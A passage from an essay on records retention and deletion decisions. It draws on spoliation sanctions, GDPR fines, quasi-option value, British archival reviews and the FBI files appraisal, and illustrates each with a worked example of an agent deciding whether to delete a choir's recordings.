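The penalty also depends on how the loss happened, so it is a poor measure of what the lost files were worth. The Madison Square Garden company lost evidence in the same lawsuit, through the fault in its email software, but paid nothing because it had made a serious effort to preserve the messages. Everlaw's *Spoliation of Text Messages and Mobile Data* describes a city that routinely wiped the phones of departing employees. The court did not find bad faith, but the city still had to pay some of its opponent's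 legal fees. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) describes a case over insurance for opioid lawsuits, in which the court found that an insurer had intentionally failed to preserve emails and underwriting records. The court ordered a jury instruction and the payment of fees, but declined to throw out the insurer's defences.

### What it costs to keep too much

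European Union law penalises organisations for keeping personal data too long. The storage-limitation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it for their stated purpose.

Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, stored tenants' payslips, bank statements and health-insurance details in an archive system that could not delete anything. Berlin's data protection authority warned the company and fined it €14.5 million in 2019. The authority's complaint was about how the company stored the data and did not depend on a leak. In June 2026 a Berlin court confirmed that the company had broken the law and could reasonably have arranged to delete former tenants' data on time (BlnBDI, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)*, 2026). But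 it cut the fine to €900,000 because the company had cooperated and worked on a technical solution (Lauwereys, *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, 2026). The judgment was still open to appeal when MLex published *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026).

Fines after a leak are larger but harder to interpret. In October 2024 an attacker reached data on 24 million contracts held by two French telephone and internet companies, Free Mobile and Free. The French regulator fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million, according to CNIL's *Data breach* (2026). Only Free Mobile was penalised for keeping data too long. Mondaq's *CNIL Sanctions Free Mobile and Free for Various Breaches of the GDPR* reports that it still had data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier. The regulator also considered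 each company's finances and the number of people affected, so the €12 million difference between the fines does not measure the penalty for keeping those records.

Keeping too many documents has a less visible cost when a company is sued, because it has to pay someone to read them. RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012) gathered costs for 57 large collections of electronic documents that companies had to produce. ENR's *How to Avoid E-Discovery Disasters* reports that collecting the documents took about 8 cents of each dollar and processing them about 19, which leaves 73 cents for review, when lawyers decide what is relevant and what is confidential. A 2018 paper from Access, which sells records-management services, puts review at about $0.60 a page, or nearly $3 million for 4.98 million pages. If lawyers mark only 5,000 of those pages as trial exhibits, review costs about $600 per exhibit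 page.

People often cite that figure to argue for deleting more, but it doesn't show how much companies spend on documents they should have discarded. A page can be irrelevant to one lawsuit and still be a current contract or a tax record that the company has to keep. None of these studies separates pages like these from the ones the company should have discarded. The large cases also aren't typical. Hubbard (2014), in *Preservation Costs Survey Final Report*, cites one study in which the median defendant in a federal civil case spent $20,000 on discovery, and another that put the cost of a "midsize" case at $3.5 million.

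Software is also making review cheaper. *Defensible Data Deletion* (2014) describes a Virginia case in which a defendant faced 20,000 hours of work to review up to two million documents, and the court let it use software to pick out the relevant ones. Language models can now read far more than that software could. As review gets cheaper, B and the threshold both fall, so a company should be slower to delete to save on legal bills, though cheaper review doesn't reduce the harm from a leak.

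The Sedona Conference, whose members are mostly American lawyers and judges, advises organisations that they may dispose of information they have no legal duty to keep, and that they should manage the risks of over-retention when planning its disposal. Most of those risks do not arise on a choir's laptop, but the risk of a leak does. Suppose that removing the clutter of a spreadsheet of members' medical conditions is worth 20, and that keeping it carries a 1 percent chance of a leak that would do harm worth 5,000. The risk of a leak adds 50 to B, which becomes 70. If losing the spreadsheet would do harm worth 100, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.7. An agent that sees a 60 percent chance that someone needs the spreadsheet should therefore favour deleting it, though the same chance would be a reason to keep the recordings.

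### Objections to the rule

If L has no upper limit, B/L can get so close to zero that even a tiny chance that somebody wants a file rules out deleting it. Some companies seem to have reasoned this way about lawsuits. Hubbard found that they preserved more than they needed because they could not predict how courts would punish a loss, and they went on to collect and review less than half of what they had preserved. The 2015 rule reduced the L that a careful company has to fear by reserving the harshest measures for intentional destruction.

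Keeping a file can lead to a remote disaster, just as deleting it can. An old file may contain the password that lets a thief into a hospital's network. Someone who counts every conceivable catastrophe has to count those from keeping as well as those from deleting, and will then find both choices equally unacceptable. It makes more sense to count only losses for which there is some evidence in the case at hand. In a full warehouse, keeping one thing also means giving up another, which may be just as valuable.

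This answer is weaker for an ordinary file on a half-empty disk, where keeping the file is almost no burden and has no obvious danger. The rule correctly favours keeping any one such file, but an owner who applies it to every file in turn will never delete anything, and clutter will build up because each file adds too little to change the decision about it. The rule is also little help when L is huge and B is small. If L is 1,000,000 and B is 20, the threshold is 1 in 50,000, and an agent has no reliable way to tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from a chance of 1 in 100,000.

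It is often possible to decide whether to delete something even if its sentimental or historical value cannot be expressed as a number. With B at 20 and p at 0.1, deletion breaks even when L is 200, so it is enough to know whether losing the recordings would be more than ten times as bad as going without the disk space. The dead singer's relatives could answer that at once. Most people make such comparisons when they decide whether a box of letters is worth storing.

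However, some people will refuse to make this comparison. The family might reject any sum for the recording, yet be unwilling to sell their house to save it. These two responses imply very different values of L, and neither is obviously the true one. The people whose judgement matters for historical value may not have been born yet. The formula is also risky to use when only the storage cost is known, because people may leave L out if they can't estimate it, which amounts to setting it at zero.

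The rule also adds everyone's gains and losses together, even though one person may gain while another loses. Oakley told the court that having a new phone was more important than saving the data on the old one. That may have been true for him, since the evidence mattered mainly to the company he was suing. If he had counted only his own interests, L would have been close to zero and he would have had no reason to pay for a copy.

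Keeping data can also cause losses for other people. Mobius Solutions, an advertising contractor for the music service Deezer, kept a copy of data on more than 46 million Deezer users after its contract ended. Deezer later reported that its users' data had appeared on the dark web. The French regulator fined Mobius €1 million, according to the EDPB's *Data breach*. That is about 2 cents per user.

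The obvious remedy is to count everyone's losses, and legal penalties encourage this by making people pay for the harm they do to others. But penalties work only if the injured person finds out and can complain. Oakley's opponent had lawyers and phone records, which Ruth Lang's relatives would not have. The Windrush landing cards show how long such a loss can go unnoticed.

Counting every gain and loss does not settle whether deletion is fair. Suppose the choir gets the whole benefit of 20 and the singer's family would bear the whole loss of 100. With p at 0.1 the total is still positive, so the rule favours deletion, although the family can only lose by it. The choir could compensate them if they turned out to want the recording, but money would not restore it. Whether the choir may take that risk depends on the family's claim to the recording, which B, L and p do not measure.

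## Waiting instead of deciding

The choir could leave the 2019 recordings on the laptop until the end of the season and see whether anyone asks for them before choosing between deleting them and keeping them for good. Economists worked out the value of this kind of delay in the 1970s, in work on wild land.

### What a delay is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to develop a tract of land now or leave it alone for the time being. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Both arguments assume that development is permanent, while an owner who leaves the land wild can still build later. They also assume that nobody yet knows how much people will value the wild land, that more will be known later, and that this knowledge could change the choice. Under these assumptions, an owner who compares only today's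 expected values will build too readily, because that comparison leaves out the chance to act on what is learned later.

Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older "option value" that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it by comparing two ways of planning after a decision not to build in the first period. The planner can wait for new information before making the second-period choice, or fix that choice in advance using average outcomes. Fisher concedes that the second method may seem irrational, but says that generations of analysts, himself included, have used it.

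For a file, let K be the value of keeping it from the next period onwards and D the value of deleting it then. Both are uncertain today. The quasi-option value is

E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of learning and then taking the better option. The second is the result of taking whichever option looks better on average now. The difference is never negative, because a person who knows the facts can always do at least as well as one who has to guess.

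Suppose that waiting until the end of the season reduces the choir's gain from deleting the folder from 20 to 18, and that the agent will know by then whether anybody wants the recordings. As before, there is a 0.1 chance that somebody does, in which case losing them would count as a loss of 100. Keeping the folder for good counts as zero.

| Choice | If nobody wants the folder | If somebody does | Average |
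|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 20 | −80 | 10 |
| Wait, then delete anyway | 18 | −82 | 8 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 18 | 0 | 16.2 |

The quasi-option value is 16.2 − 8, or 8.2. It comes entirely from the 1-in-10 chance that the agent discovers it was about to make a mistake that would lose 82. Waiting loses 2, so it gains 6.2 overall compared with deleting now. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule for companies, which is to commit money irreversibly only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information. The same rule favors waiting here, since the information is worth more than the delay loses.

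Waiting has no quasi-option value if the choir will learn nothing in the meantime. Suppose the secretary puts a date in the calendar, and nobody opens the folder or mentions it before then. At the end of the season, the agent has no more information than it has today, so it deletes the folder for an average of 8. Both terms in the formula are then 8, so the quasi-option value is zero, and the choir has lost 2 by waiting. OECD guidance therefore lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

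Most cases fall in between. If the chance of finding out is q, waiting is worth 8 + 8.2q, which beats deleting now when q is above about 24 percent. What the agent learns must also be able to raise the probability that the owner wants the folder kept above the threshold, which is 18/100, or 0.18, after a season's wait. Otherwise the agent will delete the folder either way and might as well do so now.

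Waiting can also help an owner who would otherwise keep something. If the folder had survived ten deliberate clear-outs, the chance that the conductor wants it would be about 76 percent, and the agent would keep it. Waiting would still give a 24 percent chance of learning that the folder was rubbish and gaining 18, so the quasi-option value would be about 4.3.

### Refinements and limits

News that the singer's family treasures the solo is very valuable, but only while the recording exists. Fisher credits Michael Hanemann with showing that quasi-option value is therefore a conditional value of information, which the owner gets only by waiting in the first period. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) also distinguishes it from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is 6.2 for the choir. This is lower than the quasi-option value of 8.2 because an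 agent with no prospect of news would have deleted the folder at once, for a value of 10, instead of waiting.

Fisher shows that a company can use the same formula to decide when to build a factory if the price of its product may soon rise or fall. The ability to postpone and the information the company gains by waiting are valuable only together.

The argument for waiting is most reliable when the choice is all or nothing, as with a single recording. When an owner can choose how much to delete, the prospect of learning more does not always favour deleting less now. Epstein's theorem gives a condition under which this "irreversibility effect" holds. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the theorem covers more cases than economists had recognised, but that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. For example, a choir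 that needs disk space to record tonight's concert can't make up for the shortage with twice as much space next month.

### Two reviews in Britain

British government departments have used a planned delay for paper files since the 1950s. In 1951 they estimated that they held 450,000 feet of old papers that would eventually go to the Public Record Office, whose existing records filled 207,000 feet of shelves. *‘The dreadful flood of documents’* (Rock, 2016) reports that the prime minister, Winston Churchill, took an interest after a minister told him that new filing cabinets would cost £300,000 in 1952. Churchill suggested destroying more old papers, and the government appointed a committee under Sir James Grigg, a former war secretary.

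The Grigg Committee on Departmental Records (1954) thought that junior staff could not judge whether each paper was likely to matter to historians, lawyers or social researchers, because nothing in their work had prepared them to. It proposed that departments first review a file no more than five years after it fell out of use, and destroy the papers they would not need again themselves. Departments' estimates of the share they would destroy ranged from 50 to 90 percent. When the surviving files were 25 years old, the department and someone from the Public Record Office would review them again, this time judging their historical value directly.

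The first review relies on officials remembering a piece of business and knowing whether it is likely to come up again. That knowledge fades, so the committee preferred to hold the review too early rather than too late. The second review relies on hindsight, which takes decades, and on an archivist's knowledge of research. A single review could have used the officials' memory or hindsight, but not both.

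Departments destroyed most papers at the first review, before anyone could judge them with hindsight. The committee justified this by assuming that the papers a department wanted for its own use would include the ones historians would want. It defined "own use" broadly, so that a department would keep the main papers on meat rationing, which was about to end, in case rationing had to return. The committee still accepted that departments would destroy some papers historians would have wanted.

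Ruth Lang's claim would probably have bypassed both reviews. The committee put applications for sickness benefit among the "particular instance" papers, which needed separate treatment because there were so many. It suggested keeping only papers that archivists could reduce to a statistical sample, and did not want the Public Record Office to keep others just because they might help biographers or family historians.

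People who have looked at the results disagree about them. In 1981 another committee found the system "still basically sound", though it made 61 recommendations, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 31 March 1981 vol 419 c193WA* (1981). The Public Record Office has since become part of Britain's National Archives, which judged the system outstandingly effective in its *Appraisal Policy Background Paper* (2004) and reported that later checks had found no sign of departments discarding historical material at the first review. But when Rock and two colleagues began an official history of criminal justice in 2009, much of what they needed was gone. He blames a reform designed mainly to save space and money. The National Archives was judging its own system, and Rock was looking for the papers of only one field. Both could be right, since a check across many departments can easily miss a gap that ruins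 one historian's project.

### Holds and trash folders

A disposal hold is an order that suspends scheduled destruction, usually because of a lawsuit or an inquiry. Suppose a public inquiry into refused disability claims opens while the benefits office is preparing to clear its warehouse. A hold would save all 200,000 files for now without anyone having to judge them. The office expects the inquiry's investigators to tell it which files matter, as the court and the other side's lawyers would in a lawsuit. Somebody must lift the hold when the case ends, or the files will be kept permanently without anyone having decided to keep them.

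A hold also has to reach whoever does the deleting. The hold at Madison Square Garden failed because of faulty email software. An agent clearing an employee's disk could likewise delete files under a hold if the legal department announced it only in a message the agent never saw.

With a trash folder, the news comes from people who notice that something is missing. Many online services empty the trash after a fixed period, often 30 days, while Railway's customers get 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume. Whether that is long enough depends on how often anyone uses the thing. If people open a folder once every m days on average, at no particular time, the chance that somebody looks for it within T days is

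1 − e^(−T/m)

If the choir opens a folder about once a week, there is a 99 percent chance that someone will notice it is missing within a 30-day waiting period. If the choir opens it about once a year, the chance is only 8 percent, well below the 24 percent needed to justify a wait with a penalty of 2. Keeping files in the trash on a half-empty disk has almost no penalty, though, so it is usually worth doing anyway. The penalty is higher on a full disk, because files in the trash still take up space. The trash also protects only the people who use the laptop, since the singer's family would not notice that the folder was gone, however long the choir kept it there.

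### Looking again at what was kept

The case for waiting assumes that somebody will reconsider. Rapport (1981), in *No Grandfather Clause*, argued that archivists seldom do. He thought they should not keep records they would refuse today just because their predecessors had accepted them.

In one of Rapport's examples, a federal railway agency from the First World War was about to leave its offices, so an archivist recommended taking in its chief lawyer's files and having somebody decide later which to discard. More than forty years passed before Rapport reviewed them. He spent many hours sampling the 400 feet of files, found none worth preserving, and recommended destroying them all. He explained the delay by noting that archivists don't get into trouble for keeping useless records, but their colleagues long remember if they throw away the wrong thing.

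Rapport wanted archives to reappraise their holdings every 20 to 30 years, and anyone who wished to keep something to justify keeping it. Because almost any use is conceivable, archives should ask whether they could reasonably expect anybody to ever need the item for a serious purpose. If not, they should ask how badly a future researcher would be hurt if that judgement proved wrong. The answers to these two questions roughly correspond to p and L. He also suggested a review panel and a kind of public defender who could go back to the records and check the reasoning.

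In *Invitation to a Bonfire*, Benedict (1984) replied that a second archivist usually brings a different opinion and no better evidence. Ideas of what is important keep changing, so regular reappraisal would destroy records by whatever standard prevailed at the time. She also distrusted past use as a guide, because researchers may ignore records that an archive has described badly. Her example was *Montaillou*, Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie's celebrated history of a medieval village. She wrote that if earlier archivists had judged its sources by how often people used them, the sources would have been destroyed centuries ago.

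Rapport had admitted that a single unfavourable review is enough to destroy a record, however many it has passed. If each review has an independent chance e of wrongly destroying a valuable record, the chance that the record survives n reviews is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5 percent and a review every 25 years, it has about an 81 percent chance of lasting a century. The risk builds up much faster if an agent tidies a laptop every month. Even with an error rate of 1 percent, a folder the owner wants would have only a 55 percent chance of lasting five years. A single model's errors may not be independent, in which case it might delete the folder on the first pass or never. But repeated reviews can still be dangerous if each result is partly random.

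Benedict did accept reappraisal when newly arrived records make older ones redundant, and as a last resort in a crisis. Sheila Powell, writing about Canadian immigration files in *Archival Reappraisal*, also supports it when a newer set of records covers the same activities better, or when the first appraisal proves wrong or incomplete. In these cases the archivist knows something the first appraiser did not, which is exactly when waiting has value in Arrow and Fisher's argument.

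Archivists have since moved towards Rapport's position. Ashby Crowder, writing in *Provenance XXIX* (2011), found that nearly everything published on the subject supported reappraisal in some form. Practice is less systematic. In a 1987 survey of Canadian archives that Ledwell cites in *The theory of reappraisal and deaccessioning of archival material*, 65 percent of respondents said that they regularly reappraised and removed material, but only 15 percent of these had a formal requirement to do so. Crowder also reports that when the State Archives of Michigan finally went through its unprocessed backlog, half of what it removed had already been due for destruction. A decision to keep something is provisional only if someone has the time and a reason to review it.

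### Backlogs, decay and legal deadlines

Grigg's committee saw that departments easily put off reviewing their papers, because delay did no visible harm to their daily work. Some reviewed them only when they had to move offices. Towards the end of the Second World War, the government had decided to open a store for papers awaiting review, which staff called "Limbo". By 1954, 33 departments had sent it 250,000 feet of records, and the committee believed that the store had encouraged them to put off reviewing even longer. Each year of delay added to the pile and left fewer people who remembered what was in it. The figures for the choir leave out both effects, because they assume a fixed cost of waiting and a certain answer.

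The material may also decay. Paper can sit in a box for 25 years, but a digital record may become unreadable when the software or equipment changes, as nearly happened to the surviving Apollo data tapes. Britain's National Archives warned in 2004 that digital records, and the information about who made them and why, might be lost before anyone appraised them. In *What is Appraisal?* (2022), it said the two-stage system was no longer practical for digital records and advised departments to judge value as early as possible. A department can still decide early which records to look after and delay deleting the rest.

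The law may also set a deadline for disposal. The GDPR's limit on storage does not let an organisation keep personal data merely because it hopes to learn something later. Deutsche Wohnen's archive system, which could not delete anything, was an extreme case of waiting without an end date. A disposal hold can instead require data to be kept, and European law allows for this by exempting data needed for legal claims from people's right to have their data erased. An agent that finds old tenants' bank statements therefore needs to know whether a deadline or a hold applies before it treats waiting as the cautious choice.

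### An agent that always waits

An agent could follow the argument for waiting correctly at every step and still never decide. Suppose the choir's remaining gain from deleting the folder, B, falls by 2 each season. Deleting now is worth B − 10 on average. Waiting one more season for a certain answer is worth 0.9 × (B − 2), which is larger for every B from 20 down to 2. If the agent believes each season that the answer will come in the next one, it will wait until there is nothing left to gain.

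The agent's mistake is to keep expecting an answer after repeated silence. A definite answer after four seasons would be worth 10.8 to the choir, slightly more than deleting the folder at the start, but after five it would be worth only 9, which is less. Each season without an answer should also lower the agent's estimate of the chance that it will ever get one. Once that chance is small, the agent should use the threshold rule to decide, on the evidence it has, whether to delete or keep the folder.

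Grigg's committee faced a similar problem, because a file that stayed open never became due for review. It recommended closing every file after a fixed period and putting later papers in a new one. An agent can likewise set a review date when it first postpones a deletion, and record what it expects to learn by then and from whom. Otherwise, files accumulate in a "to review" folder, and the owner must make the decisions the agent avoided, knowing less about what the files are.

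### Moving, compressing and archiving

Sometimes an owner can get most of the benefit of deleting something while still keeping it. Rapport estimated that storing the 400 feet of railway files in the National Archives' main building would have cost at least $4,000 a year. If the archive insisted on keeping them, he suggested using a salt mine, which would save money even if the archive paid the air fare of the one person in a generation who wanted to see them. Microfilming the files would have cost about $250,000 by his estimate, or more than 60 years' storage in the main building. Benedict thought microfilming was worthwhile for most archives that were short of space, but it made little sense for files that hardly anyone would read.

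For the choir, the equivalent of a salt mine is an external drive, since moving the recordings elsewhere on the same disk would free no space. If buying the drive and copying the folder reduces the gain by 3, the choir gains 17 and keeps the recordings. Deleting now gains 10 on average, and waiting a season for a certain answer gains 16.2. Moving the recordings remains the best of the three as long as the purchase, the copying and the risk that the drive fails together reduce the gain by less than 3.8. But the agent has to check the copy before it deletes the original, and leave a note where the conductor would look for the folder.

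Compression is a third option only if it is reversible. A lossless format makes a recording smaller and lets the choir recover the original sound exactly. Converting uncompressed recordings to MP3 could reduce 40 gigabytes to about 7, but it permanently discards part of the sound. That loss may not matter to someone checking how a piece went in rehearsal, but it could matter to someone restoring the only recording of a voice. An agent that converts the files to MP3 and deletes the originals has made an irreversible choice, even though every recording still seems to be there.

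None of these methods helps much when the owner wants to delete something because of what it contains. In the example of the spreadsheet of members' medical conditions, clearing the clutter was worth 20 and removing the risk of a leak was worth 50. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone needs the spreadsheet, deleting it gains 60 on average. Moving it to another drive gains only 17, after subtracting 3 for the move, if it is just as likely to leak from there.

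An owner can also pass an item on to someone who values it more. According to Crowder, the American Heritage Center at the University of Wyoming sent many of the collections it removed to archives that could look after them better. The choir could give the singer's family a copy of the solo before clearing the folder. The family would then not bear the whole risk of a deletion that benefits only the choir.

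## Retention schedules: deciding in advance by rule

A retention schedule sets in advance what will happen to every item of a certain kind, whereas waiting leaves someone to decide about each item later. If the benefits office had a rule to destroy refused claims seven years after they closed, nobody would need to open Ruth Lang's file to know what should happen to it. The rule would be quick to apply and would treat every claimant alike, but the office would destroy her three pages without anyone reading them.

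### Making and applying a schedule

According to the National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025), a US government office starts by finding out what records it has. Staff group the records into series rather than listing every document. The records in a series belong together because they concern one activity or document one kind of transaction. Refused claims would be one series and the rules on eligibility another. The National Archives advises staff to ask colleagues about their work rather than their records, since people often don't realise that the information they use every day is a record. An office can also cover several related series with one broad rule, called a "big bucket". It then has fewer rules to maintain, but staff find it harder to tell what belongs under each.

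The office then works out how long it needs each series. A record has administrative value while people use it in their work, which might be for a week if it is a request to the computer help desk, or for decades if it is a policy directive. It has fiscal value if auditors may need it to trace money, and legal value while it could protect somebody's rights. The legal value of a contract drops soon after the final payment, while a record of exposure to hazardous material may matter for as long as the exposed person lives. The office proposes a period long enough for all three purposes. The National Archives decides whether the series also has lasting historical value, which few series have.

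A period also needs a trigger, which archivists call a cutoff. "Destroy when 3 years old" counts from the day somebody created or received the record. Other instructions count from an event, such as the closing of a case. If the seven years for a refused claim ran from the refusal instead, and appeals then took six years, the file would be due for destruction only a year after the appeals ended.

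The National Archives wants triggers that any person or computer program can recognise. It discourages the instruction "destroy when no longer needed" because it leaves the decision to individual employees, some of whom destroy records too early while others keep them too long.

An archivist at the National Archives reviews the proposed schedule, questions the office and may ask to see examples. If the office wants to destroy records that no schedule has covered before, or to keep some records for a shorter time, the National Archives must publish a notice and give the public 45 days to comment. After the National Archives replies to the comments, its head, the Archivist of the United States, approves the schedule. The process usually takes six months or less for a simple schedule and a year or more for a complex one. Under this procedure, the people who protested in 1921 about the 1890 census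 could have found a public notice if they had looked for one.

The office must put an approved schedule into use within six months. Its staff file each record under a rule, start the retention period when the trigger occurs, and destroy the record when the period ends, unless a disposal hold prevents it. They transfer permanent records to the National Archives, usually after 15 to 30 years. A schedule also applies to records that existed before it, unless it states otherwise. Once a schedule is ten years old, the office must review it every five years. The National Archives can withdraw permission to destroy records if it finds that destruction would harm the government or someone's rights.

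### Reading one rule

The National Archives issues General Records Schedules for records that are common across the government, such as payroll files, drafts and copies of emails. Item 020 of General Records Schedule 5.1 would apply to much of what an agent finds on an office laptop. It covers electronic copies of records other than the official copy, if they serve the same purpose. An office may destroy them once it has preserved the official copy, and may keep them longer if its work requires.

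The rule covers only electronic copies, and only when another copy is the official one, as when an email is in both someone's inbox and the office's email archive. It excludes a copy posted on a website because that copy serves a different purpose from the one in the filing system, which is to inform the public. The rule allows destruction of a duplicate once the official copy has been preserved, regardless of the duplicate's age. An agent could understand the rule and still destroy the only copy if it assumed that the email archive was working and did not check.

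### When no rule applies

No schedule covers every record. Federal offices must treat unscheduled records as permanent until a rule for them is approved, and destroying them before then is unlawful. An office that wants to dispose of a new kind of record must therefore describe it and give its reasons.

With the opposite default, an agent would delete whatever its instructions did not protect. Both defaults lead to mistakes, but people are more likely to notice what was wrongly kept than what was wrongly deleted. Suppose the choir's schedule leaves out concert posters. If the default is to keep, the posters pile up until the secretary notices and writes a rule. If the default is to delete, they disappear, and the secretary may never learn that the schedule had a gap. Keeping by default also puts the work on whoever wants to destroy something, who knows it exists, rather than on the people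 who would miss it, who may not know it exists.

Keeping items by default can still be the wrong choice, since deleting the choir's recordings was better on average than keeping them for good. The default makes sense only as a temporary measure, and only if somebody regularly reviews the unscheduled items and writes rules for them. Otherwise, an office ends up with something like Grigg's "Limbo".

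### The FBI files

In 1946 the National Archives gave the FBI standing permission to destroy the closed files of its field offices, on the understanding that headquarters had the same information. *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (Steinwall, 1986) explains that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director until 1972, let nobody outside the bureau see its raw files, so the archivists relied on the FBI's own descriptions.

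FBI headquarters did not have the same information as the field offices. Judge Greene (1980), in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster*, found that surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' exact words normally stayed in the field offices, which sent headquarters only summaries. The field files on a subject typically took up four or five times as much space as the headquarters files. The summaries contained what headquarters needed for law enforcement, and nobody tried to include what a historian, or a person the FBI had wronged, might look for. According to a 1966 memo that Steinwall describes, agents were to request permission for illegal break-ins in a memo labelled "Do Not File", then write a second, informal one for a superior to read and destroy.

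The FBI gave archivists little information for judging its requests to destroy files. In 1975, within two months of a stronger Freedom of Information Act taking effect, the FBI asked to destroy more field files, and the National Archives promptly agreed. The Archives approved another request in 1976, and the longer of the two was about 150 words long. In 1978, after critical press reports, archivists compared 76 field files selected by FBI staff with their counterparts at headquarters, and again concluded that the field files were not worth keeping.

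Historians, journalists, campaign groups and people the FBI had investigated sued in 1979. Greene found that no archivist had seen an FBI file while approving these plans between 1946 and 1976. Steinwall reports that archivists had looked at a few files, chosen by the FBI, before the 1945 and 1946 approvals. Some archivists testified that they could judge the plans without seeing any files, which Greene called "wholly incredible". He ordered the FBI to stop destroying files until the two agencies had produced a proper plan.

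The appeal court agreed that the FBI's disposal programme was unlawful, but for narrower reasons. *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster* (Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt, 1983) held that the law required archivists to examine each schedule critically but let them choose whether to inspect the files. The 1975 and 1976 schedules gave almost no reasons for destroying anything. A fuller schedule from 1977 failed in only three respects, one being that it ignored the legal rights of people the FBI had affected. The court also rejected Greene's finding that a wish to avoid work under the Freedom of Information Act had tainted the 1977 schedule. Archivists could therefore lawfully approve a well-argued schedule without opening a file, but they could not just take an office's word that its files were worthless.

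### Reading 18,000 files

To make the new plan, a team of 17 from the National Archives had to judge about 25 million case files, held at FBI headquarters, in 59 field offices and abroad. The FBI had divided them into 214 classes, mostly by the law that might have been broken. The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) describes how the team drew a statistical sample and read nearly 18,000 files, about a third of them at headquarters and the rest in seven field offices. This time the archivists chose which files to read. They filled in a form on each file's size, contents and research potential, and a computer combined the forms into a profile of each class.

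The archivists saw some research potential in only 26.5 percent of the files they read. Thickness was the best single predictor of that potential, and two-thirds of the files were less than a quarter of an inch thick. For some classes, the plan kept every headquarters file. For others, it kept a sample of 1,500 to 5,000 files, or a smaller sample that showed only how the FBI did that kind of work. It also kept very thick files at headquarters and in some field offices. Since sampling could miss a famous case, the team wrote to about 600 scholars, advertised in journals and listed some 4,000 exceptional cases to keep whatever their class.

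The plan kept about 50,000 of roughly 300,000 cubic feet of records. More than half of what it kept came from the field offices, whose closed files the earlier schedules had treated as disposable. When the archivists compared matching field and headquarters files, they gave 60 percent of the pairs the same rating, and where the ratings differed, the headquarters file usually scored higher. But two files can be equally useful for research and contain different things, so a good rating for the headquarters file was no reason to destroy the field file. The ratings were also only the archivists' predictions, and did not measure what researchers later used.

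Bradsher (1988), in *The FBI Records Appraisal*, calls the FBI appraisal the most extensive and most costly that federal archivists had carried out. Even so, when the team rechecked its work after submitting it to the court in November 1981, it found 20 substantive errors in the retention schedule and minor inconsistencies affecting 70 of the 214 classes. The team corrected them while the court's ban on destruction was still in force. Judge Greene accepted the schedule in September 1986.

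The study's own papers then needed a schedule, which survives in the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*. The archivists had just spent most of a year showing that a summary does not replace the original, yet the schedule kept the computer database permanently and allowed the destruction of the 20 feet of paper forms behind it. The database contained almost everything on the forms except the archivists' written comments, which appeared on 40 percent of them. The National Archives now presumes that the forms are gone, along with a separate foot of comments on whole classes of files. The minutes and the final report survive, so the comments may not be a serious loss.

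### Rules or judgement case by case

Rules make disposal decisions more consistent. The National Archives tells offices not to let individual employees set retention periods for their own records, partly because uneven destruction is hard to defend in court. Outsiders can also examine a written rule before anything is destroyed. The public could not have debated 25 million FBI files one at a time, but a court could read the half-page schedule for them and see that it gave no reasons.

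A rule can also remove the temptation to destroy embarrassing files, if somebody writes it before anyone knows which files those will be. An official who must destroy every refused claim after seven years, and none before, cannot quietly discard the ones that make the office look bad. Vague wording allows that kind of selection again. The 1977 FBI schedule left the selection to "informed judgment", in practice the judgment of the FBI's clerks, and Greene thought such staff unlikely to take care to preserve documents that reflected badly on the bureau. The appeal court, however, found that the wording gave sensible guidance. Even a precise rule doesn't help if the people with something to hide write it and nobody checks. The FBI's permission to destroy closed field files was clear enough, but it rested on a false assumption that the FBI itself had supplied.

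One objection to rules is that their categories are too coarse to reflect differences between the items in them. A rule for refused claims will not distinguish Ruth Lang's file from 200,000 others. Circumstances also change after a rule is written, as they did for the Windrush landing cards and the dead singer's solo. A review every five years might catch a change in the law, but it is unlikely to catch an event like the singer's death.

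Misfiling is harder to guard against, because following the rule exactly can still destroy the wrong file. The FBI normally opened only one security file on a person and added all later material to it. Its file on Alger Hiss, the former State Department official in a famous espionage case, therefore stayed in the class for the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by government employees. A court later convicted Hiss of perjury, but a rule to destroy old Hatch Act files would have destroyed his file too.

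The list of exceptional cases was one way to address all three problems, because it took named files out of their classes. It works only for people somebody thinks to name, and no scholar would have named Ruth Lang. Iacovino's *The Development of the Principles of Appraisal in the Public Sector* reports that in 1944 Margaret Cross Norton, the state archivist of Illinois, suggested a set of questions for borderline records, including who would be inconvenienced by their destruction. That question would cover Lang's family, but somebody has to ask it about an individual file, which is the work a schedule is meant to save.

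A sensible compromise is to dispose by rule of things that are nearly always worthless, and to send a case to a person when the rule's assumptions look doubtful. The difficulty is recognising those cases without much work. The FBI's archivists could quickly check a file's thickness, but that would not help with a thin file containing three handwritten pages.

### Software that applies a schedule

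A program can apply some retention rules without understanding the records. The National Archives describes software that either destroys records when they are due or notifies a records manager. A rule based on age needs only a date, but a rule based on an event works only if somebody has recorded the event, such as the day a case closed. The program also needs a single fixed period for each record, so a range such as "between three and six years" has to be replaced with one number.

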